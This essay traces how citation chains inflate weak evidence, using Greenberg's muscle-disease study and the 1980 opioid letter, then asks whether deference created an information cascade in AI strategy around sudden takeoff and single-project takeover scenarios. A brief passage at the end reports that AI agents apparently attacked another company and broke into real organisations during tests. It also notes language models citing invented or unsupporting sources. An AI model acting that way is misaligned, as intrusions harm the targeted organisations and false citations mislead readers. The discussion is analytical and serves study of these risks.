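Greenberg (2009), in *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, traced a claim about inclusion body myositis, a muscle disease. Many specialists believed that patients' muscle fibres produced beta amyloid, a protein that accumulates in the brain in Alzheimer's disease, and that the protein injured the fibres. At least 200 journal articles had presented this as likely or established, and the belief guided research and treatment trials.

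Greenberg searched an index of biomedical papers for work on muscle disease that might mention beta amyloid or two molecules involved in making it. He read the 766 results and identified 242 papers that discussed the claim. He then extracted every relevant statement and its citations, while a colleague checked 17% of the papers, including all those with data. Of the 675 citations about the claim in the 242 papers, 636 were supportive, 18 neutral and 21 critical.

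Only a few of the papers contained data on whether the claim was true. Greenberg compared four that supported it with six that weakened or contradicted it. All four supportive papers came from the same laboratory, and two probably reported mostly the same data. The supportive papers also lacked figures on how many fibres were affected, and their tests could not reliably distinguish beta amyloid from the larger protein it comes from.

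Three of the six critical papers came from independent laboratories, which had examined 35 patients between them. They found no affected fibres in 28 patients and five or fewer in each of the other seven, although a typical biopsy section contains thousands of fibres. Two more critical papers came from the laboratory that had published the supportive ones. Its researchers had examined regenerating muscle from patients with other muscle diseases, and in every disease they found the molecules involved in making beta amyloid.

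The apparent support for the claim depends heavily on what a reader counts.

| What a reader might count | Number |
|---|---|
| Chains of supportive citations | 220,553 |
| Supportive citations | 636 |
| Papers that discuss the claim | 242 |
| Supportive data papers in Greenberg's comparison | 4 |
| Separate sets of data behind those four papers | Probably 3 |
| Laboratories that produced them | 1 |

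Suppose that each laboratory's finding is right 70% of the time and that a reader starts out 50% confident in the claim. If she mistakes the four supportive papers for the work of four independent laboratories, she will be 97% confident. If she knows that one laboratory produced them all, she will be 70% confident. Once she adds the contrary findings of the three independent laboratories, her confidence falls to 16%.

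### Bias, amplification and invention

Greenberg identified three ways citations had made the claim look better supported than it was. One was citation bias, the systematic neglect of papers that conflict with a claim. The four data papers that supported the claim received 94% of the 214 citations to all ten data papers, or about 50 each, while the six critical papers received about two each. In one critical paper, a group reported that beta amyloid came from immune cells invading the muscle, and did so in other inflammatory muscle diseases too. The group never cited this result again, although it cited other data papers about beta amyloid 104 times.

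Amplification is the growth of apparent support for a claim through citations to papers that contain no data on it. If ten papers cite a review, and the review cites four data papers, 40 chains of citations connect the ten papers to the data. If ten more papers each cite all of the first ten, they add 400 chains, but there are still only four data papers. Between 1996 and 2007, the number of supportive citations grew sevenfold and the number of supportive chains grew 777-fold. Of the chains, 95% passed through four reviews by the same research group, whereas 8% would have passed through four randomly chosen papers.

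Invention is the creation of apparent facts through citation. For example, one data paper suggested that deposits of beta amyloid "may represent early changes" in the disease. A later paper cited it and stated without qualification that the deposits appear before the fibres develop small cavities, a typical sign of damage. Greenberg found 37 citations supporting the idea that beta amyloid accumulates early, and nine led to papers that contained nothing about timing.

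Other authors cited real data but changed its meaning. Greenberg called this citation diversion and classed it as a form of invention. One of the critical papers reported no beta amyloid or related protein in three of five patients, and only a few affected fibres in the other two. Three later papers cited it as confirmation of the claim. Within ten years, those three citations were part of 7,848 supportive citation chains.

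To test how much citation bias mattered, Greenberg simulated a network in which authors who supported the claim also cited the critical findings. A standard method for ranking papers by their place in a citation network then rated five of the six critical papers as authorities, alongside the supportive ones. This evidence is weaker than it may seem because the method ranks papers by their citations, so the added citations were likely to raise the critical papers' ranks. The simulation also doesn't show how specialists would have reacted if they had read the contrary results.

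### The same claim in grant applications

Greenberg also used the US Freedom of Information Act to request 27 grant proposals from the National Institutes of Health, which released nine. All nine had received funding, and eight contained citation bias or invention. Of the applicants' 23 citations to data papers on the claim, 20 were to supportive papers, two misrepresented a critical paper as supportive, and only one acknowledged critical findings.

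One applicant justified a study by stating as fact that the proteins accumulated early in the disease, and cited two papers. In the first, one group had only hypothesized this. The second paper called it likely, but supported that by citing the first.

Greenberg argued that funding rules encourage this behaviour, because applicants need a strong hypothesis based on the current literature. That is plausible, but he saw no rejected proposals, so he couldn't test whether distorted citations improved an applicant's chances. The nine proposals were also not a random sample, as they seemed to be the ones most relevant to the claim.

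### A five-sentence letter about addiction

Another well-known case has hardly any citation chain to follow. In 1980, Jane Porter and Hershel Jick published a five-sentence letter in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They had records of 39,946 hospital inpatients, according to Becker's 2017 *BMJ* editorial. The letter, which the Association of Health Care Journalists reproduces in *A cautionary tale*, reports that 11,882 of the patients received at least one narcotic. Among those with no history of addiction, Porter and Jick found four reasonably well-documented cases of it, or about one for every 3,000 patients treated. They concluded that addiction was rare in hospital patients without such a history.

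In 2017, Pamela Leung, David Juurlink and colleagues counted citations of the letter. They found 608, compared with a median of 11 for 11 other letters from the same few weeks, according to Consumerist's *These 101 Words May Have Pushed Opioids Into Dangerous Popularity* (2017). Of the 608 articles that cited the letter, 439 (72.2%) used it as evidence that addiction was rare, as The Daily Beast reported in *How a doctor's letter kicked off America's opioid and heroin crisis*. In total, 491 articles (80.8%) did not mention that the patients were in hospital.

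That omission changed the claim, because doctors were deciding whether to prescribe opioids for months or years to people with bad backs or arthritis, and the letter contained no data on such patients. According to CBS News, one author who cited the letter wrote that pain patients with no history of abuse were "literally at no risk for addiction". None of these citations leads to evidence about long-term treatment, however many articles repeat the claim.

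Leung and colleagues believed that this pattern of citation had contributed to the North American opioid crisis by easing doctors' concerns, as WNYC reported in *Doctor Who Wrote 1980 Letter On Painkillers Regrets*. Citation counts can't measure how large that contribution was. Juurlink told CBS News that the letter had helped manufacturers persuade doctors that addiction was not a concern. Citations of the letter rose sharply after the prescription opioid OxyContin came onto the market in the mid-1990s. In 2007, OxyContin's manufacturer and three senior executives pleaded guilty to misleading regulators, doctors and patients about the risk of addiction.

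### What a pattern of citations cannot show

Both cases involve claims that spread much further than their evidence justified, but neither is clearly an information cascade. A researcher might cite only the four supportive papers on beta amyloid for any of three reasons, and her reference list would be the same in each case. She may have doubts from her own biopsies but assume that so many colleagues must be right, which could make her part of a cascade. She may know about the contrary results and omit them to strengthen her argument, which is advocacy. Or she may have carelessly copied the references from a review without reading the papers.

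Greenberg wrote only that the belief was "possibly an information cascade". He noted that citations in the network were concentrated on a few papers, as one would expect in a cascade. But well-known papers are also easier to find, so careless citing could produce the same concentration. He also thought that many authors may not have known about the critical data, since no review mentioned it. Those authors had no contrary evidence to set aside, but their agreement added no evidence for the claim.

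The laboratory that stopped citing its own critical result must have known about it. That suggests advocacy, but its members may have sincerely decided that the result was mistaken or unimportant. To find out, someone would have to ask them or find records of what they thought at the time. The grant proposals aren't sufficient evidence, because applicants write them to persuade reviewers.

The case helps explain how a claim can survive published contradiction, even though cascades are fragile in theory. Contradictory results can't break a cascade if nobody reads them, even if they are available in any library. All six critical papers had been in print for about 12 years, and nobody had published a rebuttal of their data, yet few authors mentioned them and support for the claim kept growing.

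Tracing also can't establish whether a claim is true. Greenberg did no experiments on beta amyloid. A claim based on one excellent trial may deserve more confidence than a claim based on ten poor studies. Greenberg's search covered only papers in English, and readers can disagree about whether a sentence supports a claim.

### How strongly earlier claims sway later ones

We can't judge how often this happens from cases that attract attention because their evidence was so thin. Rzhetsky, Iossifov and colleagues (2006), in *Microparadigms*, took a much broader sample. They used software to extract 3.3 million statements about pairs of molecules, such as "protein A activates gene B", from 78 journals. They put the statements about each pair in order of publication, which gave 2.5 million chains. The chains averaged about 1.3 statements, so at least two thirds of them must have contained only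 one.

Statements in the same chain nearly always agreed. The correlation between neighbouring statements was 0.99, and fewer than 5% of all statements were negative. The agreement could mean that experiments were accurate, that authors were repeating earlier statements without testing them, or that earlier statements had influenced how scientists interpreted new results.

To separate these explanations, Rzhetsky and colleagues built a statistical model. In it, an author either repeats an earlier statement or does an experiment and interprets the result in light of what others have published. The author's own result has a weight of 1, and each earlier statement has a weight that the researchers called its momentum.

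They estimated that the momentum of a single statement was above zero but less than 0.1. If the weights add up, it would take more than ten earlier statements to match a scientist's own result. Majority statements had more influence than minority ones. These scientists seem to have trusted their own evidence even more than participants in the urn experiments did, although the two estimates come from very different models.

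Most chains resembled what Rzhetsky and colleagues called "mild skepticism", in which scientists read earlier work but give more weight to their own data. Some chains looked like cascades, but the results suggest that cascades are not the usual pattern among scientists who do their own experiments. Even so, the team concluded that chains would be more likely to end with the right answer if earlier statements had less influence.

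Many statements simply repeated earlier claims. Researchers who checked 200 statements about fruit-fly molecules by hand found that only 107 were based on original experiments. A reader who took all 200 as experimental findings would overestimate the number of such findings by almost 90%. The statements all came from one species, so the proportion may differ elsewhere.

The modeling did not establish whether the published statements were mostly right. The data fitted two explanations, one in which fewer than 5% of experimental results were wrong and one in which more than 90% were. Scientists would agree with one another in both cases. The pessimistic explanation came out with a probability of 73%, but the model included no prior assumptions about which error rates were plausible. Anyone who doubts that nine in ten experimental results in molecular biology are wrong has good reason to prefer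 the optimistic explanation.

The model also left out much of the experimental detail. Gully Burns, a researcher not involved in the study, told Ganguli in *Microparadigms in cell biology?* that a future version should account for details such as the type of cell or animal used. Two statements that appear to conflict may both be true in different tissues.

### How often citations go wrong

No study has estimated what share of accepted claims spread by cascade. Researchers have instead measured how often a cited source fails to support the statement attached to it, which is simpler. Baethge and Jergas (2025), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine*, combined 46 studies that had checked about 32,000 such statements. They estimated that 16.9% were wrong in some way and that 8.0% seriously misrepresented the source. The error rate had not improved since the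 1980s, and it varied so much between studies that a new one could plausibly find anything from 5% to 46%.

Their earlier review, *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles* (2015), had put the total at 25.4%. The new total is lower, at 16.9%, because the new review corrected for studies that had counted errors per reference, even though authors often cite a reference more than once. With the same correction, the earlier studies give 17.0%, so the fall is not a sign of progress.

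Citation errors can accumulate along a chain. If 8% of citations are seriously wrong and the errors are independent, a claim has a 66% chance of passing through five citations without a serious error. The errors are probably not independent, though. *The Noisy Path from Source to Citation* (2025), an analysis of 13 million pairs of sentences from citing and cited papers, found a "telephone effect". When one paper described an original finding inaccurately, later papers that cited both it and the original were also less faithful to the original.

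The proportion of authors who rely on an intermediate paper is harder to measure. Baethge and Jergas found that in 5.3% of cases, the cited source had taken the information from somewhere else. But an author who takes a claim from a review can also copy the review's reference to the original study, which leaves no visible error if the review was accurate. *Micropublications* (Clark, Ciccarese and Goble, 2014) reports that Simkin and Roychowdhury estimated that most citations in their sample had been copied from other papers' reference lists. An author who copies a reference may still have read the study, but the copying suggests that 5.3% underestimates how often authors rely on others' accounts.

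### Checking citations by computer

Greenberg's method takes a lot of reading, so researchers have tried to automate parts of it. *Assessing citation integrity in biomedical publications* (Sarol, Ming and colleagues, 2024) presents a test collection of 3,063 citations to 100 highly cited papers. Human readers found problems with 39% of the citations. In about a third of these, it was unclear what the author was citing the paper for. Of all the citations, 18% had major errors.

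Sarol and colleagues then used computer models to label each citation as accurate, inaccurate or irrelevant. Their best specially trained model was right 59% of the time. GPT-4, a general-purpose language model, was right 65% of the time but identified very few of the inaccurate citations. Labelling every citation as accurate would have been right about 64% of the time. Human readers also found the task difficult, and their agreement on these labels was only fair in the early rounds.

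More recent systems have done better, although they used different tests. In *DeepSciVerify*, Sadeghi, Khajavi and colleagues (2026) had language models check a claim against the cited paper's abstract first and search the full text only if the answer was uncertain. Their system scored 86.7 out of 100 on a measure that accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, and it settled 67% of cases from the abstract alone. *RefVerifier* (2026) describes a test on eight real manuscripts, which is closer to ordinary use. Choosing from four possible verdicts, the system agreed with a human reader 71% of the time. It often labelled a claim "partially supported" when the reader considered it fully supported, so an editor using it would have to investigate many false alarms.

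Other tools check only whether a cited paper exists, which matters more now that language models sometimes invent references. In *GhostCite*, Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) examined 56,381 papers on artificial intelligence and computer security and found invalid citations in 1.07% of them, with an 80.9% increase in 2025. The benchmark *CiteAudit* (2026) also tests whether references match real publications. Every reference in Greenberg's network could pass such a test, because it doesn't check whether the cited paper supports the claim.

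Language models that write literature summaries also attach real sources to statements those sources don't support. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Wu and colleagues, which found that 50% to 90% of answers from seven models were not fully supported by their cited sources. Even with web search, about 30% of GPT-4o's individual statements lacked support. Those models are no longer current, but anyone who uses a language model to trace a claim should still open the papers it cites.

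Even a more accurate citation checker would not replace the subject search or the count of independent sources. If a paper cites a review for a claim and the review contains that claim, a checker will normally approve the citation. Sarol and colleagues told their models to treat such indirect citations as accurate. Every citation in a chain can therefore pass even when all the evidence comes from one laboratory. A program that examines only a paper's citations also can't detect contrary studies that the paper leaves out.

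## Whether a few early texts set the agenda of AI strategy

Greenberg's citation chains led back to laboratory evidence, such as biopsies, that readers couldn't check by reading about it. In AI strategy, which studies how advanced AI will arrive and what people should do about it, the original source is usually an argument. Readers can check an argument by reading it, so a researcher who accepts a much-cited one may well have judged it for herself.

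Some people in AI strategy suspect that a handful of early writers did most of the field's thinking. This suspicion combines two claims that need different evidence. The first is that early texts determined which questions researchers would study. The second is that later researchers believed the texts' answers without evidence or judgment of their own. Agreement in the field would be a belief cascade only if the second claim were true. The first could be true without harming anyone's reasoning, because a student can take a question from a famous book and reach the opposite answer.

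A useful test case is the idea of a sudden takeoff led by a single AI project. Takeoff is the period when AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it. If it lasted only days or weeks, nobody would have time to correct mistakes, and the goals of the first system might matter more than anything else about AI.

### Good's loop

The statistician I. J. Good set out the underlying argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He imagined a machine far better than any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. In 1965 there were no cases of machines improving machines for Good to measure. Much of his paper concerns how the brain might store meaning and memory, because he thought designers would need to understand the brain, human thought,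 or both.

Good's premises don't determine how fast the loop would run, because they hold whether it speeds up, keeps a steady pace or slows down. Suppose each generation of machines is twice as good at design as the last, and the first takes 12 months to design its successor. If every successor is equally hard to design, the next steps take 6 months, 3 months and so on, and any number of generations fits into two years. If each successor is twice as hard to design as the last, every step takes 12 months. If each is three times as hard, the steps take 12, 18 and 27 months, and so on.

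The argument also does not show that one project would lead. Suppose all projects improve at the same rate and one is six months ahead of its nearest rival. The leader is about 1.4 times as capable as that rival if ability doubles every year, and 64 times as capable if it doubles every month. A fast takeoff could therefore turn a small lead into a decisive one, unless rivals copied the leader's methods or bought access to its machines.

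Good began his paper by claiming that human survival depended on building an ultraintelligent machine early. Many later writers accepted his argument that such a machine would design even better ones, but they feared it would cause human extinction, so they evidently hadn't just copied his conclusion.

### A debate and a book

In late 2008, the economist Robin Hanson and the self-taught researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argued on a blog about AI takeoff. Yudkowsky co-founded the organisation now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which later published the exchange as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). "Foom" was Yudkowsky's word for the moment when a single AI improves itself so quickly that it outstrips the rest of the world.

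Yudkowsky relied heavily on human evolution. Human and chimpanzee brains have much in common, yet only humans build cities and rockets, so a modest improvement in a mind's design might produce an enormous gain in ability. Hanson argued from economic history. Growth sped up with farming and again with industry, and each time large parts of the world sped up together because progress came from many small innovations that spread.

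Hanson expected dramatic economic change, but he doubted that one small project would race ahead of everybody else. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, a later reply by someone on Yudkowsky's side, quotes him as expecting a transition of roughly a decade, after which the world economy might double every few months, compared with every fifteen years now.

Each man had only a few historical cases to draw on, and they disagreed about which ones resembled AI. No experiment available in 2008 could have settled the disagreement. But their readers could see the reasons on both sides, whereas people in the basic cascade model see only other people's choices.

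Yudkowsky, the writer most closely associated with sudden takeoff, opened *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) with Good's paragraph describing a loop of machine self-improvement. The paper asks how much an AI would gain by reinvesting its intelligence in improving itself, and treats the answer as unknown. One section compares local intelligence explosions with distributed ones, and the last calls the whole subject "an open problem".

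The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom quoted the same paragraph in *Superintelligence* (2014), which brought the idea to a much wider audience. He expressed the speed of a takeoff as a ratio:

rate of improvement = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the skilled effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is the system's resistance to improvement. Once an AI does most of the work of improving itself, optimisation power grows with its ability, and improvement accelerates unless recalcitrance grows at least as fast. Bostrom called a takeoff fast if it took minutes, hours or days, moderate if it took months or years, and slow if it took decades or centuries. He tended to think the quicker takeoffs were more likely.

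He thought that whether one project would dominate depended on how long the takeoff lasted compared with the leader's head start. To estimate likely head starts, he looked at earlier technological races, such as the one for the atomic bomb, which the Soviet Union first tested four years after the United States. If the head start was months or years, a takeoff lasting days would almost certainly have a single leader, and one lasting decades would probably have many participants.

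Bostrom made the argument clearer and more conditional, but he added little evidence about recalcitrance, the quantity that mattered most. Three texts that quote or contain Good's paragraph still amount to one argument, just as Greenberg's reviews all traced back to the same few data papers. Unlike a reader of those reviews, though, a reader of *Superintelligence* can examine the whole argument in the text itself.

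### Evidence that people deferred

The best-known internal criticism came from Ben Garfinkel, a researcher at Bostrom's institute, the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford. He gave his talk, *How sure are we about this AI stuff?* (Garfinkel, 2018), to members of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has supplied much of the field's money and staff. He said that the published case for a catastrophic AI accident consisted mostly of *Superintelligence* and Yudkowsky's essays. Most of it predated the rise of deep learning, the method behind today's AI systems.

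In the standard scenario in this writing, a single system made a massive jump in ability, and people then gave it a simple goal, which it pursued with disastrous results. Garfinkel pointed out that in machine learning, researchers usually supply a goal or some form of feedback first, and the system becomes capable as it trains. He also saw no reason why human preferences should be impossible for a machine to learn, since machines had already learned to recognise faces and fly helicopters, tasks that nobody can describe precisely in rules.

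Much depended on this small literature. According to 80,000 Hours (2020), a careers organisation in the same movement, arguments for working on AI had motivated millions of dollars in donations and many career changes. Few sceptics had examined those arguments in print. *Thoughts on Ben Garfinkel's "How sure are we about this AI stuff?"*, a written response to the talk, said "We have no good critics". Prominent sceptics in machine learning, such as Andrew Ng and Yann LeCun, thought the arguments so obviously wrong that they didn't write a detailed reply.

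A thin literature shows that people had little to rely on, but it doesn't show that they copied others. Garfinkel acknowledged that many people in AI safety gave other reasons for their work, and that some of their arguments were unpublished. Those reasons might have been good, but while they stayed unpublished, colleagues could see only that clever people had joined the field.

Better evidence of copying comes from people who describe their own decisions. In *The problem of graceful deference* (2025), Tsvi Benson-Tilsen recalled being asked around 2016 why he was working on decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose. He gave a technical justification, but now wishes he had admitted that he was mostly following Yudkowsky, and that he also found the subject interesting and had the mathematics for it. He added that the technical reason was also true, but that giving it hid his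 deference from whoever was asking.

He believes that this kind of deference did serious harm. In his view, the field put too much effort into technical research and too little into persuading people not to build dangerous AI, and nobody corrected the balance because so many had adopted it from the same person. In a follow-up, *Tools for deferring gracefully*, he wrote that deference "causes information cascades and correlated failures".

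Wei Dai, a longtime participant in these debates, replied that the over-deference was avoidable. He said Yudkowsky's strategic mistakes had seemed obvious to him at the time, and that he had argued against them in public. One was the belief that a small team could win the race to build advanced AI while also making it safe. That plan makes most sense if a single project can take off alone, so Dai's complaint is relevant to the test case. Dai wondered whether people had missed the mistakes because Yudkowsky wrote so confidently, or because some of them worked for an organisation Yudkowsky had founded. Benson-Tilsen answered that being paid had made him feel more obliged to think for himself.

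In *Some thoughts on deference and inside-view models* (2020), Buck Shlegeris writes that the case for AI safety research convinced him the first time he heard it, although he had heard only a sketch. He later listed objections he hadn't considered at the time, starting with the possibility that AI might become powerful gradually. He thinks there are good answers to all of them, and he was still convinced ten years later. His early belief was his own judgment, but it was poorly informed because the argument he had heard was incomplete. Researchers who were all convinced by the same sketch would share its gaps even if none of them copied each other.

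Shlegeris also had the impression, though he wasn't sure, that student members of the movement had become less sceptical since 2015, when he and his friends argued constantly about priorities. He suggested that the movement's message had become more consistent, which would leave newcomers with fewer visible disagreements to think about. Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, objected to Shlegeris's remark that people's opinions generally improve the longer they spend in the movement. Ngo replied that on any question where the whole movement is wrong, more time inside it will make people's opinions worse, and they won't notice.

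The most common feedback on *Will AI end everything?* (2023), a talk about the chance that AI will cause human extinction, was that it helped listeners feel they could think about the question themselves instead of deferring. At least some of the audience must have been deferring before, although people who send feedback aren't a representative sample.

*On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (Garfinkel, 2022) contains probably the most direct evidence that beliefs spread by deference. Yudkowsky had just published a post saying that humanity was almost certain to lose control of AI and die. Garfinkel wrote that the post caused a big reaction despite containing no significant new arguments, and that he couldn't imagine it having nearly as much impact if anyone else had written it. He concluded that Yudkowsky's stated beliefs influenced people beyond the effect of his reasons. That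 is plausible, but the post may have frightened people without changing their estimates of the risk, which nobody measured before and after it was published.

Some people in the field may have kept quiet to protect their careers rather than out of deference. In early 2023, about ten members of the movement wrote anonymously that they feared losing grants if they criticised its basic assumptions, because a few closely connected funders paid for most of the work. Their evidence was largely personal experience. If they were right, part of the public agreement came from career pressure, and anonymous opinions would be more divided than public ones.

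### How much a copied number matters

The argument over Garfinkel's 2022 post was about whether people should adopt a pioneer's answers as well as his questions. Garfinkel thought Yudkowsky's estimates of the risk deserved no more weight than those of other established researchers. He pointed to Yudkowsky's record of dramatic predictions, including one from his youth that nanotechnology would probably kill everyone within about a decade. Garfinkel later admitted that he had given too little support for his main conclusion and that his examples could well have been a biased sample.

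Ngo was among the strongest critics of the post. He agreed that Yudkowsky tended to be overconfident, but thought deference is mainly useful for deciding which ideas to take seriously. Very few people produce important new ideas, and those who do will make some bad predictions. On this view, it was reasonable for Yudkowsky to have had a large say in the field's agenda, and his exact probabilities mattered much less.

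Rohin Shah, also an AI researcher, replied that the probabilities matter a great deal to anyone allocating money. Preventing an extinction-level pandemic helps in only one future in 10,000 if AI is 99.99% certain to kill everyone, but in more than half of futures if the risk from AI is below 50%. Shah had heard the 99.99% figure second-hand, and Ngo guessed that Yudkowsky's overall estimate was nearer 95%. Even at 95%, work on such pandemics would be only a twentieth as valuable as if AI posed no risk.

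Ngo thought that this calculation took one of Yudkowsky's opinions in isolation from the rest. Suppose Ngo gives Yudkowsky's key claims a 10% chance of being right, while Yudkowsky gives them 90%. Ngo would first halve the 90% to correct for overconfidence and then give the resulting 45% a weight of 0.3 against his own 10%. The combined estimate is

0.3 × 45% + 0.7 × 10% = 20.5%

That is about twice Ngo's own figure, a small change compared with the other uncertainties in choosing research to fund. Shah was unconvinced, because giving one worldview a fifth more of the budget is a large change for everyone else.

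Ngo also pointed out that judging people by their track records could encourage a cascade. Someone who publishes her independent impressions will look less accurate than a colleague who adjusts every opinion towards the average. If the field rewards the colleague, its members end up deferring to people who are themselves deferring.

One of his own arguments may have a similar problem. He thought the movement's shift towards Yudkowsky's views over the previous decade was far better evidence of Yudkowsky's reliability than any of Garfinkel's examples. The shift would be good evidence if members had reached their views independently. But if many of them moved because they trusted Yudkowsky, treating their agreement as further evidence of his reliability is naive inference, because it counts his opinion twice.

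### Dissent and independent concern

AI strategy has had public critics of the sudden-takeoff view from the start, whereas a field in a belief cascade about that view should have few. Hanson published his objections six years before *Superintelligence* appeared, and Yudkowsky's own organisation reprinted them.

Paul Christiano, then a safety researcher at OpenAI, made the most influential later case for a gradual takeoff in *Takeoff speeds* (2018). He argued that before anyone builds an extremely powerful AI, someone will build a slightly worse one, which will already be changing the world. He called a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within one year. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year, so even his slow takeoff would be faster than the world economy has ever grown. Christiano also answered the argument from chimpanzees.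 He said they were much worse at developing technology than they might have been because evolution had not been selecting them for it, whereas AI developers work directly on useful abilities and are less likely to leave such a large gain undiscovered.

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, questioned the single-project scenario in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He expected AI to speed up AI research through many specialised services, without needing one self-improving agent at the centre. Three of the best-known critics of the scenario in Bostrom's book were affiliated with his Future of Humanity Institute. Drexler and Garfinkel worked there, and Hanson was a research associate.

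These critics are good evidence that the field didn't simply believe the early texts, and fairly good evidence that those texts set its agenda. Christiano and Drexler were answering questions that Yudkowsky and Bostrom had made central, about how fast AI would take off and whether one system would lead. Researchers who started from existing machines asked different questions. Garfinkel's example was *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Dario Amodei and colleagues, which describes how present-day learning systems can misbehave and doesn't depend on a sudden jump in AI capability.

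Several eminent scientists have also given their own reasons for concern. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who helped invent deep learning, both said in 2023 that the abilities of recent language models had changed their minds. They knew those systems far better than most people in AI strategy did, so their opinions are separate evidence. They weren't completely independent, because the arguments about risk had been circulating for years. They also endorsed only the broad claim that AI could be catastrophically dangerous, which lends little support to the narrower claim that a single project will leave everyone else behind within days.

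The most enthusiastic defence of the movement's reasoning is *Effective altruism has very good epistemics* (2026). Its author used to wonder whether the movement had adopted its ideas about AI because they were accurate or because they were catchy. After getting to know its leading thinkers, he decided they vetted their arguments with great care. He also thinks events have proved them right, since they warned about AI and pandemics when most people ignored both.

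His account is useful evidence about how the leaders work, and he gives an example of internal disagreement. He credits the philosopher Toby Ord, one of the movement's founders, with the best arguments against an imminent intelligence explosion, although Ord considers one reasonably likely. But the essay is weaker evidence about everybody else. He says he wouldn't trust himself to rank threats to humanity alone and is glad he doesn't have to. That may be a sensible way to divide the work, but his agreement adds little to the judgment of the people he trusts. The successful predictions were also about how important AI would become, and sceptics of sudden takeoff, such as Hanson and Christiano, expected AI to be enormously important too.

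A field can also agree without any copying, because people who find an argument convincing are more likely to join the field that studies it. Suppose 1,000 students hear the case for sudden takeoff and 100 are persuaded. If half of those 100 take up AI strategy, along with 1% of the other 900, the field gains 59 people, and 85% of them believe in sudden takeoff. All 59 judged the argument independently, yet 90% of the students who heard it were unconvinced. In *Ingroup deference*, a debate about whether members should trust their own movement, one participant argued for moving towards outsiders' opinions on questions where the movement's views were unusual from the beginning. Another replied that whether to do so depends on the movement's record, and that its openness to possibilities that sound like science fiction had served it well over the previous decade.

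### Whether opinions moved

If belief in sudden takeoff was a cascade, modest public evidence should have broken it among careful reasoners and hardly moved naive ones.

Deep learning provided the first test of the early case for a fast takeoff. According to Garfinkel, a number of people became significantly more sympathetic to a slow takeoff once arguments for it appeared in print. He took this as a sign that the early case had gaps, and that high confidence in a fast takeoff had been unreasonable in the early and mid-2000s. He didn't claim that the field had turned against fast takeoff, and he gave no numbers.

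The shift shows that the idea was not locked in, at least for the people who changed their minds. But they may not have been in a cascade, since someone who had studied Yudkowsky's arguments closely and found them convincing could also have changed her mind on reading Christiano's. To find out whether they had been in one, we would need people's independent impressions from before 2018, and nobody seems to have asked for them.

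Another possible sign is "justification drift", Garfinkel's term for when a community's interest in AI stays constant while its reasons change. He treated it as a warning sign of motivated reasoning. Some drift has clearly happened, since many people who now work on AI risk would not give a sudden jump in one system's abilities as their main reason. They may have been attached to the conclusion and looked for new support, but it is equally possible that the conclusion had several good arguments behind it and the best was not published first. Knowing when each person adopted each reason would help decide between these explanations, but such records are rare.

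The second test is under way. Good's loop requires AI that does AI research, which has been measurable since 2025. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that its AI model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development work, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make those ratings. OpenAI (2026), in *Research acceleration*, announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which carries out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, but said that people still set the priorities. Help Net Security (2026), in *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, noted that people had to step in during more than half of the successful tasks that lasted four to eight hours.

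Both companies were evaluating their own products, so outside checks are valuable. Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave AI agents the questions behind unpublished research papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Two cases are better evidence of what went wrong than of how often it happens. Ramez Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, saw no upward trend in OpenAI's scores on real research tasks.

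So far, the evidence goes against the classic scenario of one project pulling away and is closer to what Hanson and Drexler expected. When Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models, revised its general index in early September 2026, models from Anthropic and OpenAI tied for first place. The same month, Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that recursive self-improvement, the modern name for Good's loop, "is starting to happen across the industry".

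None of this refutes a sudden takeoff. Its supporters can reasonably say that AI has only begun to contribute to AI research, and that one project could pull ahead quickly once people stop being the bottleneck. Both sides expected AI to start contributing at some stage, so careful people on either side should change their minds only a little. We don't know whether they have changed them at all, because no published survey seems to have asked the same researchers the same question about takeoff before and after these measurements.

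### Agreement to slow down

The events of September 2026 probably weren't a cascade, though they looked more like one than anything in the history of takeoff. On September 12, Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, that proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Altman, who runs OpenAI, agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised to match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators, and Musk, whose company also builds AI models, posted "Dario is right" (ANI, 2026, *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development*).

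After one prominent person spoke, others quickly agreed in public. Devenow and Welch's first source of herding, payoffs that depend on what others do, fits this better than an information cascade does, because the first choice both conveyed information and changed what the options were worth. A company that slows down alone may lose customers and staff to its rivals, but it loses much less if they slow down too.

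Suppose two companies each choose whether to slow down or race. If both slow down, each gets 3. If both race, each gets 1. If only one slows down, it gets 0 and the other gets 2. A company that thinks its rival will slow down with probability q expects 3q from slowing down and 1 + q from racing, so it does better by slowing down if q is more than 50%. A rival's public promise can raise q from 40% to 60% and so change the company's best choice from racing to slowing down, although neither company has learned anything new about how dangerous AI is.

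If a company racing alone gets 4 instead of 2, racing is worth 1 + 3q, which is always more than 3q, so each company does better by racing whatever it expects the other to do. Leaders could still endorse a slowdown, because they give up little by endorsing one, but without enforcement their companies would have no reason to carry it out. We can't tell from the endorsements alone which of these two situations the companies are in.

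Anthropic's promises fit the idea that payoffs depend on rivals. It committed unilaterally only to the outside evaluators, which a company can accept whatever its competitors do, whereas coordinating the pace of progress requires the other companies. The companies also had their own evidence. OpenAI had found in July that its AI agents had probably attacked another company, Hugging Face, and Anthropic had disclosed that its models had broken into real organisations during tests. These incidents were public by September, so Altman didn't have to infer hidden evidence from Amodei's essay.

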